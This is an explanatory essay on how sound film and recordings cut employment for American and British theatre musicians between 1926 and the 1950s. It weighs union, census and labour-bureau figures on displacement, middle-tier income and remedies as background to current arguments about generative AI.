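# What recorded sound did to working musicians, and what it suggests about generative AI

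## How musicians earned a living before recordings replaced them, to 1926

Recorded sound is sound stored on a cylinder, disc or strip of film so that a machine can play it back without the performers. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and for its first half-century it did little harm to working musicians. Between 1926 and the 1950s, however, cinemas, radio stations and bars switched to recordings for music they had once hired musicians to play. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union of professional instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, fought back with advertising, strikes, hiring agreements and a fund that the record companies paid for.

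People now cite this history when they argue about generative AI, meaning software trained on existing works that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, but they disagree about what the history shows. TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026) reports the view of AI's boosters that musicians are repeating an old panic, and recalls that some members of Britain's Musicians' Union wanted to ban synthesizers and drum machines in 1982. *AI Does Not Pose Major Threat to Concert Music*, in the student newspaper The Oberlin Review, accepts that artists have lost careers to machines before, and cites the arrival of sound film as proof.

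Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* (2026) compares AI with the player piano, which played itself from holes punched in a paper roll, and concludes that the worst fears about that instrument did not come true. The stakes today are real. By February 2026 the song-generating service Suno had two million paying subscribers, and its marketing offered to remove the need for session musicians. But the comparison depends heavily on the choice of machine. The player piano put few pianists out of work, while sound film put thousands of theatre musicians out of work within a few years.

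The comparison contains four claims about what happened to musicians, and evidence can bear on each of them:

- Recording destroyed jobs. Checking this takes counts of working musicians before and after, and some way to tell displacement from a general slump. Displacement is the loss of paid work because a technology now does it. A cinema organist whose employer installs a soundtrack has suffered displacement. A café violinist whose employer goes bankrupt in a depression has lost work too, but no machine took it.
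- The middle tier lost the most. The middle tier means people who earn a steady living from creative work without being stars: the second clarinet in a theatre pit, say, and neither the famous conductor nor the barber who plays dances on Saturdays.
- Income moved to the top, as a few performers whose recordings sold everywhere took money that had once gone to many local players.
- Some of the remedies worked, in the sense that they put money or work into the hands of the musicians who had lost it.

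In economics, a technology is a substitute for workers when it lowers demand for them and a complement when it raises that demand. A player piano that replaces a restaurant's pianist is a substitute, and a record that leads people to go and hear the band is a complement.

### Engagements, contractors and second jobs

Few musicians in nineteenth-century America earned their whole living from playing. Many were semi-professionals, who had another trade and played to add to their income. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the American Federation of Musicians, describes musicians working at picnics, dances, parades and funerals, with permanent symphony orchestras only in a few of the largest cities. Most players had no lasting employer. Someone who wanted a band went to a contractor, who knew which players were free and quoted a price for the whole group. Contractors competed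 by quoting less, which left less to share among the players, and a musician with no other work that week could hardly refuse.

The recording historian Tim Brooks (1997), in a review of James Kraft's book *Stage to Studio*, gives a happier account. He calls the decades after the Civil War a "golden age", in which growing cities wanted entertainment, players with only passable skills could find work, and the work was cleaner and safer than most. The two accounts are partly compatible, since engagements can be plentiful but short-lived. But the testimony from New York supports Leiter on how comfortable the ordinary player was.

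In 1916 S. M. Berg, a composer and small music publisher who wrote for the film trade press, published *Musical Conditions in New York* to answer the many musicians who had asked him about their chances in the city. The union had about 7,000 members there, and he guessed that another 8,000 players worked outside it. The leading theatres hired only union men, but only about a third of the musicians in hotels, restaurants, cafés and cabarets belonged. The union's rate for picture theatres ran from $28 to about $40 a week for two shows a day, seven days a week. Union men in need quietly worked for less, and Berg knew qualified players who would have taken $18 for a seven-day week but could not find work even at that rate. These are one man's impressions, and he plainly meant to discourage newcomers. Still, they describe a market with far more players than good jobs a decade before sound film.

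Musicians were also losing some kinds of work for reasons that had little to do with records. Leiter lists touring stage companies, the big balls of the fraternal societies, music at picnics and excursions, and travelling concert bands, which all declined or vanished in the first quarter of the century. Prohibition, the national ban on selling alcohol, then closed many of the places where musicians had played for drinkers. Attributing the whole difference between 1900 and 1935 to recording would therefore overstate its effect.

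### Why players wanted the theatre

Theatre pit jobs were the exception to this insecurity. Berg called a post in a leading dramatic theatre the easiest job in the business, but said a stranger could not get one because the same men had held them for years. Leiter agrees that theatre musicians had the most permanent and desirable jobs in music. He notes that even in 1926, a symphony manager found it hard to tempt a good theatre player away.

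Joseph Weber, who led the AFM for most of the first four decades of the twentieth century, told its delegates that a factory that loses a week to a strike can make the goods later, but a theatre that closes for a night never recovers the takings (Weber 1931, *President Weber's Annual Report*). That gave musicians unusual power over theatre owners. Union locals used it to demand better hours, a minimum number of players and, in many cities, a contract for the whole season. As the film business settled down, owners could predict how long a season would last, and players without contracts generally worked about as long as those who had them. Weber had every reason to praise the union's achievements at its own convention, but Kraft's history, as summarised in H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*, also puts theatre wages in the late 1920s well above those of other skilled workers.

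Leiter estimates that theatres employed only a few thousand musicians before the cinema. Leiter counts about 1,000 houses that presented plays, musical comedy, burlesque or vaudeville, and says that some 200 orchestras, averaging eight men each, or about 1,600 musicians in all, provided most of the jobs.

### Records, piano rolls and the law of 1909

Records were on sale throughout this period. Companies began to exploit them seriously around 1900, issued discs by celebrity singers from 1903 and could record orchestras from 1913. Leiter judges their early effect on musicians "salutary". He argues that records replaced live players on some occasions but also got a large public interested in music, and that the resulting demand for performances more than made up for the loss. He gives no figures to support this, and the influence of records is hard to separate from that of growing cities and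 rising incomes. Brooks also finds that vaudeville and other live entertainment kept booming through the first two decades of the century, which supports only the weaker conclusion that any harm from records was too small to stop the growth.

Technical limits gave players some protection. According to Lost Magazine's *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"*, only eight members of the US Marine Band played on the cylinders it made for Columbia's first catalogue in 1890, because the recording process could not handle a full brass ensemble. Early recording also made few performers rich. Brooks gives the example of Charles Prince, who led Columbia's studio orchestra for 25 years and went back to teaching music in his old age, while the company's founder died a millionaire. A few stars did very well, but the rest of the best-known studio performers lived, as far as Brooks can tell, comfortable middle-class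 lives.

The most famous warning of the period was *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, by the composer John Philip Sousa (1906), a former conductor of the Marine Band. Sousa wrote that American working families owned great numbers of pianos, violins and banjos, which kept many teachers in work, but that families were now buying machines instead. He argued that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, so amateurs would disappear and teachers would lose their pupils. He also feared for country bands and dance orchestras, and expected that eventually only "the mechanical device and the professional executant" would remain.

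Sousa admitted to a personal interest. Companies paid composers nothing for putting their music on rolls or records, and a bill then before Congress would have changed that. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, shows that the essay was part of a campaign for public support of copyright reform, and notes that later writers have called Sousa a hypocrite because his own band recorded a great deal. The Talking Machine World (1906), a record trade paper, complained at the time that he had hardly left the limelight since the hearing on the bill. None of this makes his forecast wrong, but it explains why an essay about children and lullabies ends with several pages on the meaning of "writings" in the Constitution.

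The legal dispute was over what counts as a copy. A federal appeals court had ruled that a perforated roll was not a copy of the sheet music, because nobody reads it as notation and its holes merely work the valves of a machine. The Supreme Court agreed in 1908, in *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* Congress responded the next year with a new copyright law that required royalties for rolls and records. It set the royalty at two cents a copy, and once a composer had allowed one company to reproduce a piece, any other company could do so at that rate. The money went to the owner of the composition, and the Act gave no share to the people who played on the recording. Musicians would contest that omission for decades.

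Sousa's essay was a poor forecast. Scientific American notes that player pianos did not put music teachers or concert pianists out of work, that the rolls created some new jobs in performing and punching them, and that the young Fats Waller and Duke Ellington practised with them. Travelling concert bands like Sousa's did disappear, though Leiter does not blame records. Recordings eventually did great harm to professional performers, the one group Sousa had expected to survive.

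### How silent film filled the pits

The film projector was the technology that changed musicians' lives before 1926, and it helped them by creating jobs in theatres. Films were a novelty, mostly an extra item on vaudeville bills, until longer pictures on several reels arrived in 1909. Weber recalled that some exhibitors tried showing the silent films without music, but audiences missed the glamour of the theatre, so owners hired musicians. Many more theatres were built in the 1910s, and many towns ran short of musicians, especially organists. By the mid-1920s, supply had caught up with demand. According to Leiter, theatres employed 22,000 musicians in 1926, about ten times as many as before the film industry developed.

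The figure agrees fairly well with what Weber told his delegates. Of roughly 140,000 AFM members at the union's height, about 60,000 made their living from music alone. Around a third of those worked in theatres, compared with barely a tenth before the cinema. Kraft estimates a lower share, about a quarter of professional instrumentalists in 1928. By either estimate, a large part of the profession had come to depend on theatres for work.

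Most of these players worked alone or in small groups. *Going to the Movies*, a film-history chapter on the years 1915 to 1928, reports a 1922 survey of exhibitors by the trade paper *Motion Picture News*. Among theatres that described their music, 29 percent had an orchestra, 46 percent an organ and 25 percent only a piano. Nearly two-thirds of the orchestras had five players or fewer, and fewer than 2 percent of theatres had more than ten. Another 15 percent of respondents skipped the question, probably because they had no live music. The percentages are rough because the trade paper never published the number of replies, but they show that the picture palaces of Broadway were not typical.

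Pay in ordinary theatres improved all the same. One Indiana owner spent $12 a week on a musician in 1912 and $35 in 1922. He reckoned the dollar had lost about half its value in between, so the real increase was nearly 50 percent. A model budget for a 1,000-seat theatre in the 1928 *Film Daily Yearbook* allowed $40 a week for the organist and $50 for the manager. These were middle-tier jobs, but the worst of them were grim. A music magazine in 1920 described exhausted, underpaid pianists playing broken-down instruments in bad light.

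Theatre owners paid musicians because music sold tickets. When the largest theatre in Fresno, California, asked its patrons in 1924 what drew them there, 28 percent named the music and 10 percent named the films.

### A complement that became a substitute

The projector was therefore a complement to the theatre musician's work, but it also took audiences from touring companies that had employed their own musicians. Picture houses were also a market for machines that could substitute for musicians. *Better Music at Smaller Cost*, by Wente and Buhler, studies the mechanical instruments that manufacturers were selling to cinema owners in the 1910s, and its title gives the sales pitch. Even before 1926, whether a machine helped musicians or replaced them depended on who bought it and what they had been paying for until then. A phonograph in the parlour was mainly an alternative to silence or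 the family's own playing, whereas a recording that could fill a theatre in time with the picture competed with the orchestra.

In 1926 Warner Brothers showed New York audiences the Vitaphone, a system that synchronized film with recorded sound. Until then, film had created work for theatre musicians and recordings had done them little harm, but most of them would lose their jobs once the two were combined.

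The 22,000 jobs of 1926 were the peak of a boom less than twenty years old, so a loss measured from that year looks larger than one measured from 1905. The loss was just as great for the musicians themselves, whichever year is used. Thousands had learned the cinema organ because picture houses badly needed organists, and Weber told his delegates in 1931 that machine-made music had hit those players hard.

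## Sound film and the end of theatre orchestras, 1926 to 1934

Warner Brothers' Vitaphone played music from a phonograph disc, which an attachment in the projection booth kept in step with the picture. The first film to use it, *Don Juan*, appeared in August 1926. The next year the Fox Film Corporation demonstrated Movietone, which recorded the sound on the film itself. Discs made extra work for projectionists, who had to handle them, keep them synchronized and adjust the volume during the show. Warner gave them up in 1930, and according to *When the Talkies Came to Hollywood* (1956), cinemas then scrapped their Vitaphone equipment and bought sound-on-film projectors. The difference hardly mattered to musicians, because both systems supplied a complete orchestral score with the picture.

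The recorded score, rather than recorded speech, put theatre musicians out of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) stressed this in an August report on the amusement industry. A theatre owner who received the music with the film no longer needed musicians to accompany it. *Labor Troubles*, a film-history chapter on the unions, describes how Fox and Warner even supplied recordings of entrance, overture and exit music to play while the curtain was closed.

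### Why owners switched

Leiter calculates how much a large theatre saved by dismissing its orchestra. Fifteen players at an average of $60 a week cost $900 a week, or $46,800 a year, excluding the conductor. Sound equipment for a house with 2,500 to 3,500 seats cost $13,500 to $15,000, so the owner recovered the price in 15 to 17 weeks, not counting running costs.

Most theatres were much smaller and saved less. Equipment for a house with 750 to 1,250 seats cost $9,000. An owner who employed only an organist, at the $40 a week allowed in the 1928 model budget, would have needed more than four years to recover that sum in saved wages. Even with five players at the same rate, it would have taken 45 weeks. Higher ticket sales gave small owners another reason to buy. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of the change to sound, reports that Fox's general manager said in July 1929 that cinemas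 were doing 30 percent more business than in 1928. *Music History* (2010), published in the New York musicians' union magazine, Allegro, puts weekly attendance at 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930. It adds that owners could now show films all day without regard to union rules on musicians' hours.

The films that removed the orchestra also added voices, so rising attendance does not prove that audiences were indifferent to live music. Some managers thought the public missed the players. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Tinned Music* (1929), a report from London, describes three large cinemas that had rehired their bands. Others could not afford to, because they were still paying for the sound equipment.

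American theatres converted to sound quickly. The country had 140 sound machines in August 1927 and 1,300 wired theatres at the start of 1929. Two years later, 13,128 of its 21,993 theatres were wired.

### How contracts delayed the dismissals

Many theatre owners could not dismiss their musicians as soon as the sound equipment arrived, because contracts often ran to 31 August and some lasted several years. An owner could wait for the contract to expire, buy it out, or pay the orchestra to do almost nothing.

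St. Louis musicians were especially good at getting paid for idle time. According to *Labor Troubles*, players at the Grand Central cinema once drew full salaries for seven weeks without playing. After musicians picketed in early 1928, the owners agreed to stop wholesale layoffs and kept seven players at the Grand Central. The seven played for two or three minutes between films and received a full week's pay. These concessions cost the owners little compared with what they had already saved by laying off other players.

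The contracts protected the union for about two years. By August 1928 it had renegotiated half of its 300 theatre agreements, mostly at existing rates of pay but with smaller orchestras. Weber said that his members had lost only about 350 jobs. By the end of the year as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work. A Seattle owner who had offered to keep eight players closed his theatre rather than accept the fifteen the union wanted. The St. Louis players eventually accepted five players per theatre and a pay cut of $13 a week.

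In May 1929 the San Francisco local sued, unsuccessfully, to stop theatres from using sound equipment unless they also employed an organist or an orchestra. By 1931, as Leiter recounts, Weber had to admit that a musicians' strike could no longer close a single theatre.

### Counting the lost jobs

The best national figures come from a 2 percent tax that the AFM levied on working members' earnings for a defence fund. The union's treasurer reported how many theatre musicians paid it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these counts for the three years from 1928 to 1931, and Leiter gives the figures for the other years.

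| Year | Musicians employed in US theatres |
|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1928–29 | 19,780 |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 |
| 1934 | 4,100 |
| 1950 | 4,085 |

Theatres lost about four-fifths of their musicians' jobs in eight years and never restored them. The tax figures still show almost 10,000 theatre musicians in 1930–31, so employment must have taken at least another year to fall to around 5,000. Leiter writes that it was around that level from 1930 onwards. Of the 4,085 musicians still working in theatres in 1950, only 18 were organists.

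The tax covered only union members, and most small-town players did not belong to a union, so the true loss was probably larger. The count is still useful for checking claims made at the time. In 1929 the AFM said 3,000 theatre musicians were unemployed, while a rival body, the Musical Mutual Protective Union, claimed 35,000, more than all the country's theatres had employed at their peak. Weber's estimate later that year, in Time's *Weber v. Robots*, was 10,000, closer to the tax figures.

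At first, theatre owners saved money by employing fewer musicians, and those who kept their jobs earned about as much as before. Leiter puts the total weekly wages of theatre musicians at almost $1 million in 1929 and under $700,000 in 1930, or about $50 for each musician employed in both years.

The Depression began in the middle of this collapse. Theatres cut almost 6,000 musicians between 1928–29 and 1929–30, but cinema attendance was still rising, so a slump in filmgoing cannot explain those losses. By August 1931, the bureau reported, the Depression had recently begun to hurt cinemas seriously, and owners who needed to save money dropped vaudeville acts first, along with the musicians who played for them. These cuts hit theatres that combined films with stage shows, which sound had largely spared. The grandest of them employed orchestras of 50 to 75, and ordinary ones employed between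 7 and about 40. Theatres that showed only films had employed between one and seven players and now needed none.

Sound film was therefore the main cause of the losses up to 1930, while the later losses had several causes. Stage entertainment had begun to decline before either sound film or the slump. The number of theatres in the country that could take a touring play fell from 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 in 1927, before sound pictures had spread.

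### Washington, D.C.: a test away from the worst of the Depression

To get better evidence on this point, the bureau published a study of Washington, D.C., in November 1931. It chose the city because it believed the Depression had hurt Washington less than it had hurt any other city of its size, and because every cinema there had installed sound.

Washington had 50 cinemas, 38 for white audiences and 12 for Black audiences. The first sound equipment arrived in December 1927, and by the middle of 1930 every cinema had converted to sound or closed. But musicians in the white cinemas kept their jobs until October 1930, when a new agreement between the union and the cinema owners took effect and most of the musicians lost their jobs at once. In some cinemas, the old contract had protected musicians for more than two years after the sound equipment arrived.

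The white theatres dismissed 100 permanent musicians and 8 relief players, about 60 percent of the total. Theatres for Black audiences dismissed 21 of their 23 musicians, or 91 percent. The table shows where the permanent jobs had been.

| Type of theatre | Musicians before sound or the 1930 agreement | Musicians after |
|---|---|---|
| White: three large downtown houses with stage shows | 78 | 61 |
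| White: first-class downtown, films only | 58 | 8 |
| White: smaller downtown | 5 | 0 |
| White: first-class neighbourhood | 15 | 1 |
| White: other neighbourhood | 14 | 0 |
| Black: all theatres | 23 | 2 |

The difference between 60 and 91 percent comes almost entirely from three large downtown theatres, which still needed an orchestra for vaudeville and kept most of their players, at least for the winter season. The other white theatres cut their permanent musicians from 92 to 9, a loss of 90 percent, nearly the same as in the Black theatres. But Black musicians started from a worse position. None of those in the Black theatres belonged to a union, and the two organists who remained earned $37.50 a week, about half the pay of organists in the first-class white theatres.

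Projectionists in the same buildings did well. Before sound, the white theatres employed 69 licensed operators and 34 assistants. Afterwards they employed 107 licensed operators. The former assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40, and in the larger theatres to $85. If bad business had caused the musicians' dismissals, projectionists would probably have suffered too. The comparison is imperfect, because a cinema needs a projectionist however poor its takings, but the pay rises are hard to reconcile with a slump.

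The bureau also traced what had happened to 101 white musicians about a year after they lost their theatre jobs:

- 11 had full-time work in music, mainly in hotels and restaurants.
- 19 had part-time work in music, such as teaching or playing on the radio.
- 21 had taken jobs outside music.
- 22 had no job at all, of whom 13 lived on the earnings of a husband, wife or child and 9 had no support.
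- 20 had left Washington, some for jobs elsewhere and some to look for one.
- The bureau could not trace the other 8.

Its investigator visited about 50 of these musicians at home. One organist who had earned $62 a week became the theatre's chief usher at $10, plus $15 for doing its advertising, and later became assistant manager of a different theatre at $40. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week as an organist to $16 in a department store, and then to about $25 in a clothing shop. A former concertmaster, aged 53, was making $25 a week from a part-time band post and a job in a music store, and feared he was too old to find another orchestra. A few had done well. One player had been studying law and started practising law a week after his dismissal, and a pianist who already had an advertising business found that it grew faster once he stopped playing.

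The investigator found only two or three families in desperate need, but most of the musicians disliked their new circumstances and hoped to return to music. Their chances were poor. Fewer than half of the 443 Washington local members who regarded music as their main occupation had permanent or temporary work as musicians.

The Washington case is strong evidence that sound film caused the dismissals, but weaker evidence of how long the harm would have lasted in normal times, because the musicians were looking for work in 1931, when the Depression affected even Washington. The bureau followed only white musicians, so it is unknown how the 21 musicians from the Black theatres fared.

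### The same collapse in British cinemas

British cinemas converted later than American ones, and their musicians lost their jobs even faster. Izod's *Screen Tests* gives figures that a Glasgow union official kept for Scotland. In September 1929, 14 Scottish cinemas had sound and 70 musicians were out of work. A year later only 27 cinemas had not converted, and between 480 and 500 musicians were unemployed. By January 1931 about two dozen musicians still had work, in no more than ten rural cinemas.

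*Talking Films*, a press report sent from London in September 1928, forecast that two-thirds of Britain's musicians might lose their work within two years. It also reported that the Musicians' Union was asking for a guarantee that cinemas would keep at least a third of their players, to supplement the recorded music or take over when the machinery failed. In Scotland, at least, cinemas kept far fewer than a third.

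Pay then fell for the musicians still working, because managers could hire experienced unemployed players for less. The union had boasted of record membership in January 1928, but it soon lost so many members that it had to dismiss some of its organisers. Teaching offered little work, since the profession had no openings to attract ambitious pupils. A writer in the union's journal observed in 1932 that the wireless and gramophone had also made learning an instrument less attractive to amateurs. Sousa had made a similar prediction about amateurs in 1906.

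*When Squawkies Became Talkies* (Izod, 2020) draws on the union's records and a cinema trade paper. It finds that owners were eager to dismiss their orchestras, and that the dismissals added to unemployment the Depression was already causing. The effects of sound are therefore harder to separate from those of the Depression in the British figures than in the Washington study. But the British figures do show that the collapse did not depend on anything peculiar to American theatres or to the AFM.

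### The jobs that sound film created

Leiter estimates that the film studios created about 200 new jobs for musicians to record soundtracks, at $500 a week, roughly ten times the average theatre wage. Weber counted about 250 studio players in Hollywood in 1930, and the Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) reported that a total of 400 musicians in Hollywood and New York made recordings that theatres across the country repeated 17,000 to 20,000 times.

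By Leiter's figures, the studios paid musicians about $100,000 a week. Theatre musicians' total weekly wages fell by roughly $300,000 between 1929 and 1930. The studio jobs thus replaced perhaps a third of the wages lost that year but only about 3 percent of the jobs, so the new income went to far fewer musicians. These are round numbers, and the studio jobs did not all appear in the same year.

The studios wanted only the best players, who could do delicate recording work, and the average theatre musician did not qualify. Many hundreds travelled to Los Angeles anyway, but almost all failed to find studio work, and some had to borrow money to get home. Weber eventually allowed the Los Angeles local to deny film work to musicians who transferred from other cities. People far from the studios were slower to see how few jobs there were. In April 1929 the New York Times argued that the crisis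 was over, because the industry had spent more than $20 million on sound studios and each now kept two or more orchestras.

Good orchestral posts were also hard to find. Leiter says symphony orchestras had 20 applicants for every vacancy in 1929. Composers fared much better, because the studios were making musicals and wanted theme songs for other films. George and Ira Gershwin accepted $100,000 from Fox at the end of 1929 to write the songs for their first sound picture.

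Radio was the other growing employer. Weber told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from broadcasting, not counting featured stars. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in the whole of 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But individual players earned little from this work. In four weeks of April 1931 the station paid 81 musicians $5,086, or about $63 each, which was less than a Washington theatre musician on the union scale earned in a week. Some of the 81 may already have had other jobs.

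Sound film created many more jobs in the projection booth. Under union agreements, two licensed operators now ran a machine that one man and a boy had run before. Membership of the union that represented projectionists, stagehands and studio mechanics rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. Representatives of the five big theatre chains told the bureau that the newly wired theatres had added more operators than the roughly 10,000 musicians they had dismissed. The claim served the chains' interests, and the Washington figures do not support it, since the total there barely changed. Even if the claim was true, the new jobs did not help musicians, because the additional operators were not former musicians and the two unions had no arrangement for moving people from orchestras to projection work.

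Projectionists also lost some of their gains. Their work became more routine once theatres stopped using discs. Many of the union's agreements began to expire in August 1930, and New York operators accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years.

### Film actors kept an occupation but not always a career

Sound also threatened silent-film actors, but studios hired other actors to replace those with unsuitable voices. Theatre owners hired no musicians to replace the organists they dismissed.

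A few famous failures, such as the romantic lead John Gilbert, whose first talkie made a preview audience laugh, prove little by themselves because acting careers often end suddenly. In *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, Hanssen (2020) used data on nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940, and found that the transition to sound substantially increased the number of careers that ended, among minor actors as well as stars. The transition also generally raised the chance that an actor still working in films would drop out, even though the total number of film actors rose.

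This is consistent with *The Birth of the Talkies*, which calls it a myth that most silent stars lost their careers as soon as they spoke. Sound can make failure more likely without making it the usual result. It also gave some fading performers, including William Powell and Myrna Loy, a second chance. The actors' union Equity counted 2,800 newcomers the studios had brought in for the talkies.

Early sound films had smaller casts and fewer crowd scenes, and *Labor Troubles* reports that extras earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927. By 1930 the producers' casting agency had 17,541 people registered and work for about 800 of them a day, at $9.13 each.

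## Whether the profession shrank: union and census counts since 1910

American theatres employed about 18,000 fewer musicians in 1934 than in 1926. That alone does not show that the profession shrank, because dismissed players could have joined dance bands or taught. The census and the AFM's membership counts are long series that cover musicians of every kind. The census, taken every ten years, counted people who gave their occupation as musician or music teacher, and its total hardly changed in the 1930s. Union membership fell by almost a third between 1929 and 1934, then more than doubled by 1947. Both are poor measures of how many people made a living from music, and the few estimates of that number disagree.

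### The census count from 1910 to 1940

The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* gives 139,112 musicians and music teachers for 1910, 130,165 for 1920 and 165,044 for 1930. The correct figure for 1940 is 161,536, but the machine-read text of the table has 101,536, which would mean a fall of nearly 40 percent in ten years. Hooks (1947), in *Women's Occupations Through Seven Decades*, a study for the Labor Department, gives the total as 161,536, of whom 66,256, or 41.0 percent, were women. With the lower total, women would have made up 65 percent. A later Census Bureau compilation, *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, has 167,000 for 1940, probably because it sorts occupations slightly differently.

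The table below uses Hooks's series. Her totals before 1940 are slightly higher than the published ones because she raises them by about 1 percent to match the 1940 categories and includes children aged 10 to 13. The number of men is the total minus the number of women, and the last column is the total divided by the census population.

| Year | Musicians and music teachers | Women | Men | Per 10,000 people |
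|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 140,703 | 84,478 | 56,225 | 15.3 |
| 1920 | 131,568 | 72,678 | 58,890 | 12.4 |
| 1930 | 166,779 | 79,611 | 87,168 | 13.6 |
| 1940 | 161,536 | 66,256 | 95,280 | 12.3 |

In the decade after sound film arrived, the number of people in the occupation fell 3 percent, or about 10 percent relative to the population. The occupation's biggest relative decline, nearly a fifth, came between 1910 and 1920, after decades of rapid growth from only 16,332 people in 1870. Cinemas were hiring thousands of players during that decline, so the count must depend heavily on something other than playing jobs, most likely teaching.

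### Teachers in the count

The census did not separate teachers from players, because many people did both. Hooks reports that 53 percent of the women at work in this occupation in 1940 were self-employed or employers, which she takes as a sign that many gave private lessons. Of the men at work, 60 percent earned a wage or salary from a private employer. The number of women is therefore a rough guide to teaching and the number of men a rough guide to playing, though some of the organists whom Washington cinemas dismissed were women and plenty of men taught.

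Hooks attributes the fall among women to a decline in private music teaching, and other figures in her tables fit that explanation. The number of piano and organ tuners fell from 6,823 in 1930 to 5,219 in 1940, as one would expect if fewer households kept up a piano. The Depression also cut the number of women in other arts in the 1930s, but only by 3 percent among artists and art teachers and 3 percent in acting, dancing and other entertainment, compared with 17 percent in music.

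Recorded music may have reduced the demand for lessons, but its spread does not closely match the timing of changes in the number of women in the profession. That number fell 14 percent in the 1910s, which fits Sousa's 1906 prediction that teachers would lose pupils to machines. But it rose almost 10 percent in the 1920s, when families could buy a radio as well as a phonograph.

Hooks's explanation for the rise among men is less convincing. She says that radio and commercial entertainment expanded the field in which most of them worked. At the start of the 1930s, though, radio supported far fewer musicians than theatres had dismissed. Bars and restaurants hired more players after Prohibition ended in 1933. Even so, part of the increase may be men who called themselves musicians but had no work.

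### Musicians without work

The 1930 census recorded people's usual occupation, whether or not they had a job. The 1940 census counted the labour force, meaning people who were working or looking for work. When the Census Bureau compared the two, it adjusted for changes in the occupational categories but not for this change in who was counted. Under either rule, a theatre violinist who had lost his job still counted as a musician as long as he described himself as one and wanted work.

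The 1930 count was the highest up to that point, even though enumerators took it in April, when theatres already employed about 8,000 fewer musicians than in 1926. The 1940 count also includes people on government relief projects, which at their peak employed almost 15,000 musicians and music teachers, by Leiter's figures. Time's *A.F.M.'s Ultimatum*, from 1937, put the number of musicians whom recordings had left permanently unemployed at 11,000. Any of them who still hoped to play in 1940 belonged in the census total. The comparison tables do not separate people with jobs from people without, so they show only that fewer than 161,536 were employed.

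Falling hours are even harder to see in a count of people. In 1931, most of the Washington union members who considered music their main occupation had no work in it, but a census taker asking for usual occupation would still have recorded them as musicians.

The census also included people who earned little from music. It recorded about 15,000 Black musicians, music teachers, actors and other performers in 1930. According to Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma*, a study of US race relations, many of them probably earned most of their income in other occupations.

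### Why union membership rose

AFM membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, a loss of about 45,000. Theatres cut about 16,000 musicians over those years, which would explain only about a third of the loss even if all of them had left the union. Most of those who left must have worked elsewhere, or played only occasionally and stopped paying dues when money was short.

Union membership then recovered faster than full-time work did. Time's *Petrillo v. Artists*, from around 1940, puts membership at 130,000, and by 1947 it had reached about 216,000. The end of Prohibition explains some of the difference, because much of the new work in bars and restaurants was in the evening, when people with day jobs could do it.

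The union's own rules explain more. Leiter says that musicians outside the AFM normally could not earn a living by playing, so anyone who wanted even occasional engagements had a reason to join. Joining was also cheap. The national union capped locals' admission fees at $50 and took only $1.60 a year from them for each member. James Petrillo, who became its president in 1940, said that admission was relatively easy. When a congressman asked in 1948 whether a man who put records on a turntable could get in, a witness replied that the union would probably hand him some cymbals and call him a cymbal player.

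The AFM wanted these members because part-time players outside the union could undercut its rates. It also admitted music copyists, arrangers and orchestral librarians from 1936, and later pressed famous concert soloists to join. Leiter adds that people were more inclined to join a union they knew helped its unemployed members. Such help could therefore increase the number of people counted as unemployed musicians.

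By 1947 the AFM had 216,000 members. The 1950 census counted only about 166,000 musicians and music teachers in the United States, including those who belonged to no union. Some AFM members lived in Canada, but tens of thousands of the others must have given the census a different occupation.

### How many lived by music alone

The middle tier falls within the group that made a full living from music, and two estimates of that group's size come from the late 1940s. Leiter reports a 1947 estimate that about 32,400 of the 216,000 AFM members earned their living solely as musicians. About twice as many made part of their living in other occupations, and more than 86,000, about two in five members, had given up playing because there was no work or their interests had changed.

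Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi*, a profile of Petrillo from about 1948, says instead that 80,000 of the union's 215,000 members were full-time musicians. It says Petrillo cultivated the support of members such as tavern pianists, burlesque drummers and a small-town clerk who played the piccolo.

Weber estimated that about 60,000 people lived by music alone before the theatres dismissed their orchestras. If the lower estimate of 32,400 is right, the group then shrank by almost half. If the higher estimate of 80,000 is right, it grew by a third.

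There are reasons to distrust both estimates. The 32,400 is exactly 15 percent of 216,000, and the other two groups come to about 30 and 40 percent, so somebody probably applied round percentages to the membership total. Leiter says that nobody had made an accurate study of how members worked. His estimate appears in an account of congressional hearings at which Petrillo argued that part-time musicians who wanted full-time work should count as unemployed, and a low number of full-time players helped that argument. Time does not explain its figure, and may have used a looser definition of "full-time" that included musicians who also taught or took other work in a slack month. Weber's phrase is closer to the definition behind the lower estimate, so a fall is more likely. But his 60,000 was also a union leader's round number, and the size of any fall is very uncertain.

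The census and union membership counts are evidence against the claim that recordings nearly emptied the occupation. About as many people called themselves musicians or music teachers in 1940 as in 1930. But neither series records annual earnings or weeks of work, so a steady total cannot show that the middle tier survived. A cellist who went from a season's contract in a theatre to two dances a week dropped out of the middle tier, but the census still counted him as a musician and the AFM still counted him as a member.

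### Official counts since 1950

Later counts use several definitions.

| Year | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 162,000 or 166,000 | Musicians and music teachers, under two versions of the census categories |
| 1960 | 198,000 | Musicians and music teachers |
| 2024 | 169,800 | Jobs as a musician or singer, including self-employment |
| 2025 | 36,180 | Wage and salary jobs as a musician or singer |

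The number of musicians and music teachers grew by about a fifth in the 1950s, when television was spreading, but their share of the workforce fell over the longer run, from 37 of every 10,000 workers in 1910 to 34 in 1930 and 29 in 1960. The census counted players and teachers together, so its figures do not show which group grew after 1950.

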